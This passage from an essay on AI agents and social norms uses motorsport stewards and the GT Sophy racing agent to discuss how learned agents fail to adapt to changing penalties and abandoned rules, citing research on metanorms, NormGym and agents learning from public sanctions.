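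A new steward is harder to adapt to, because the track and the cars look the same as before. Rules about how to punish violations are called metanorms, and *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that they vary substantially between societies. A human driver who sees a strict steward penalise two rivals for light contact can leave more room for the rest of the race. GT Sophy's published inputs don't include penalties given to other drivers, so it would drive as before. To adapt, it would need to observe those penalties and to have trained under stewards of varying strictness. It would also need to learn from them, which the language models in *NormGym* did badly.

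Norms also change, and *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots trained on examples of good conduct may keep following norms that people have abandoned. The agents that learned from public sanctions could have this problem, because Vinitsky and colleagues stopped the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps. When they let the classifiers keep learning in the cleaning game, the group's earnings rose early and then fell quickly, possibly because a classifier forgets how to judge an offence once agents stop committing it.

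Formula 1's former rule about leaving space at the exit of a corner would make a useful test. If the FIA brought it back, the overtaking driver would have to leave the other car more room, even though the cars would be no wider and collisions no more damaging. A human driver could start leaving the space at the next race, but an agent that had learned only that contact is penalized would keep squeezing its rivals at the exit until engineers changed its reward and retrained it.
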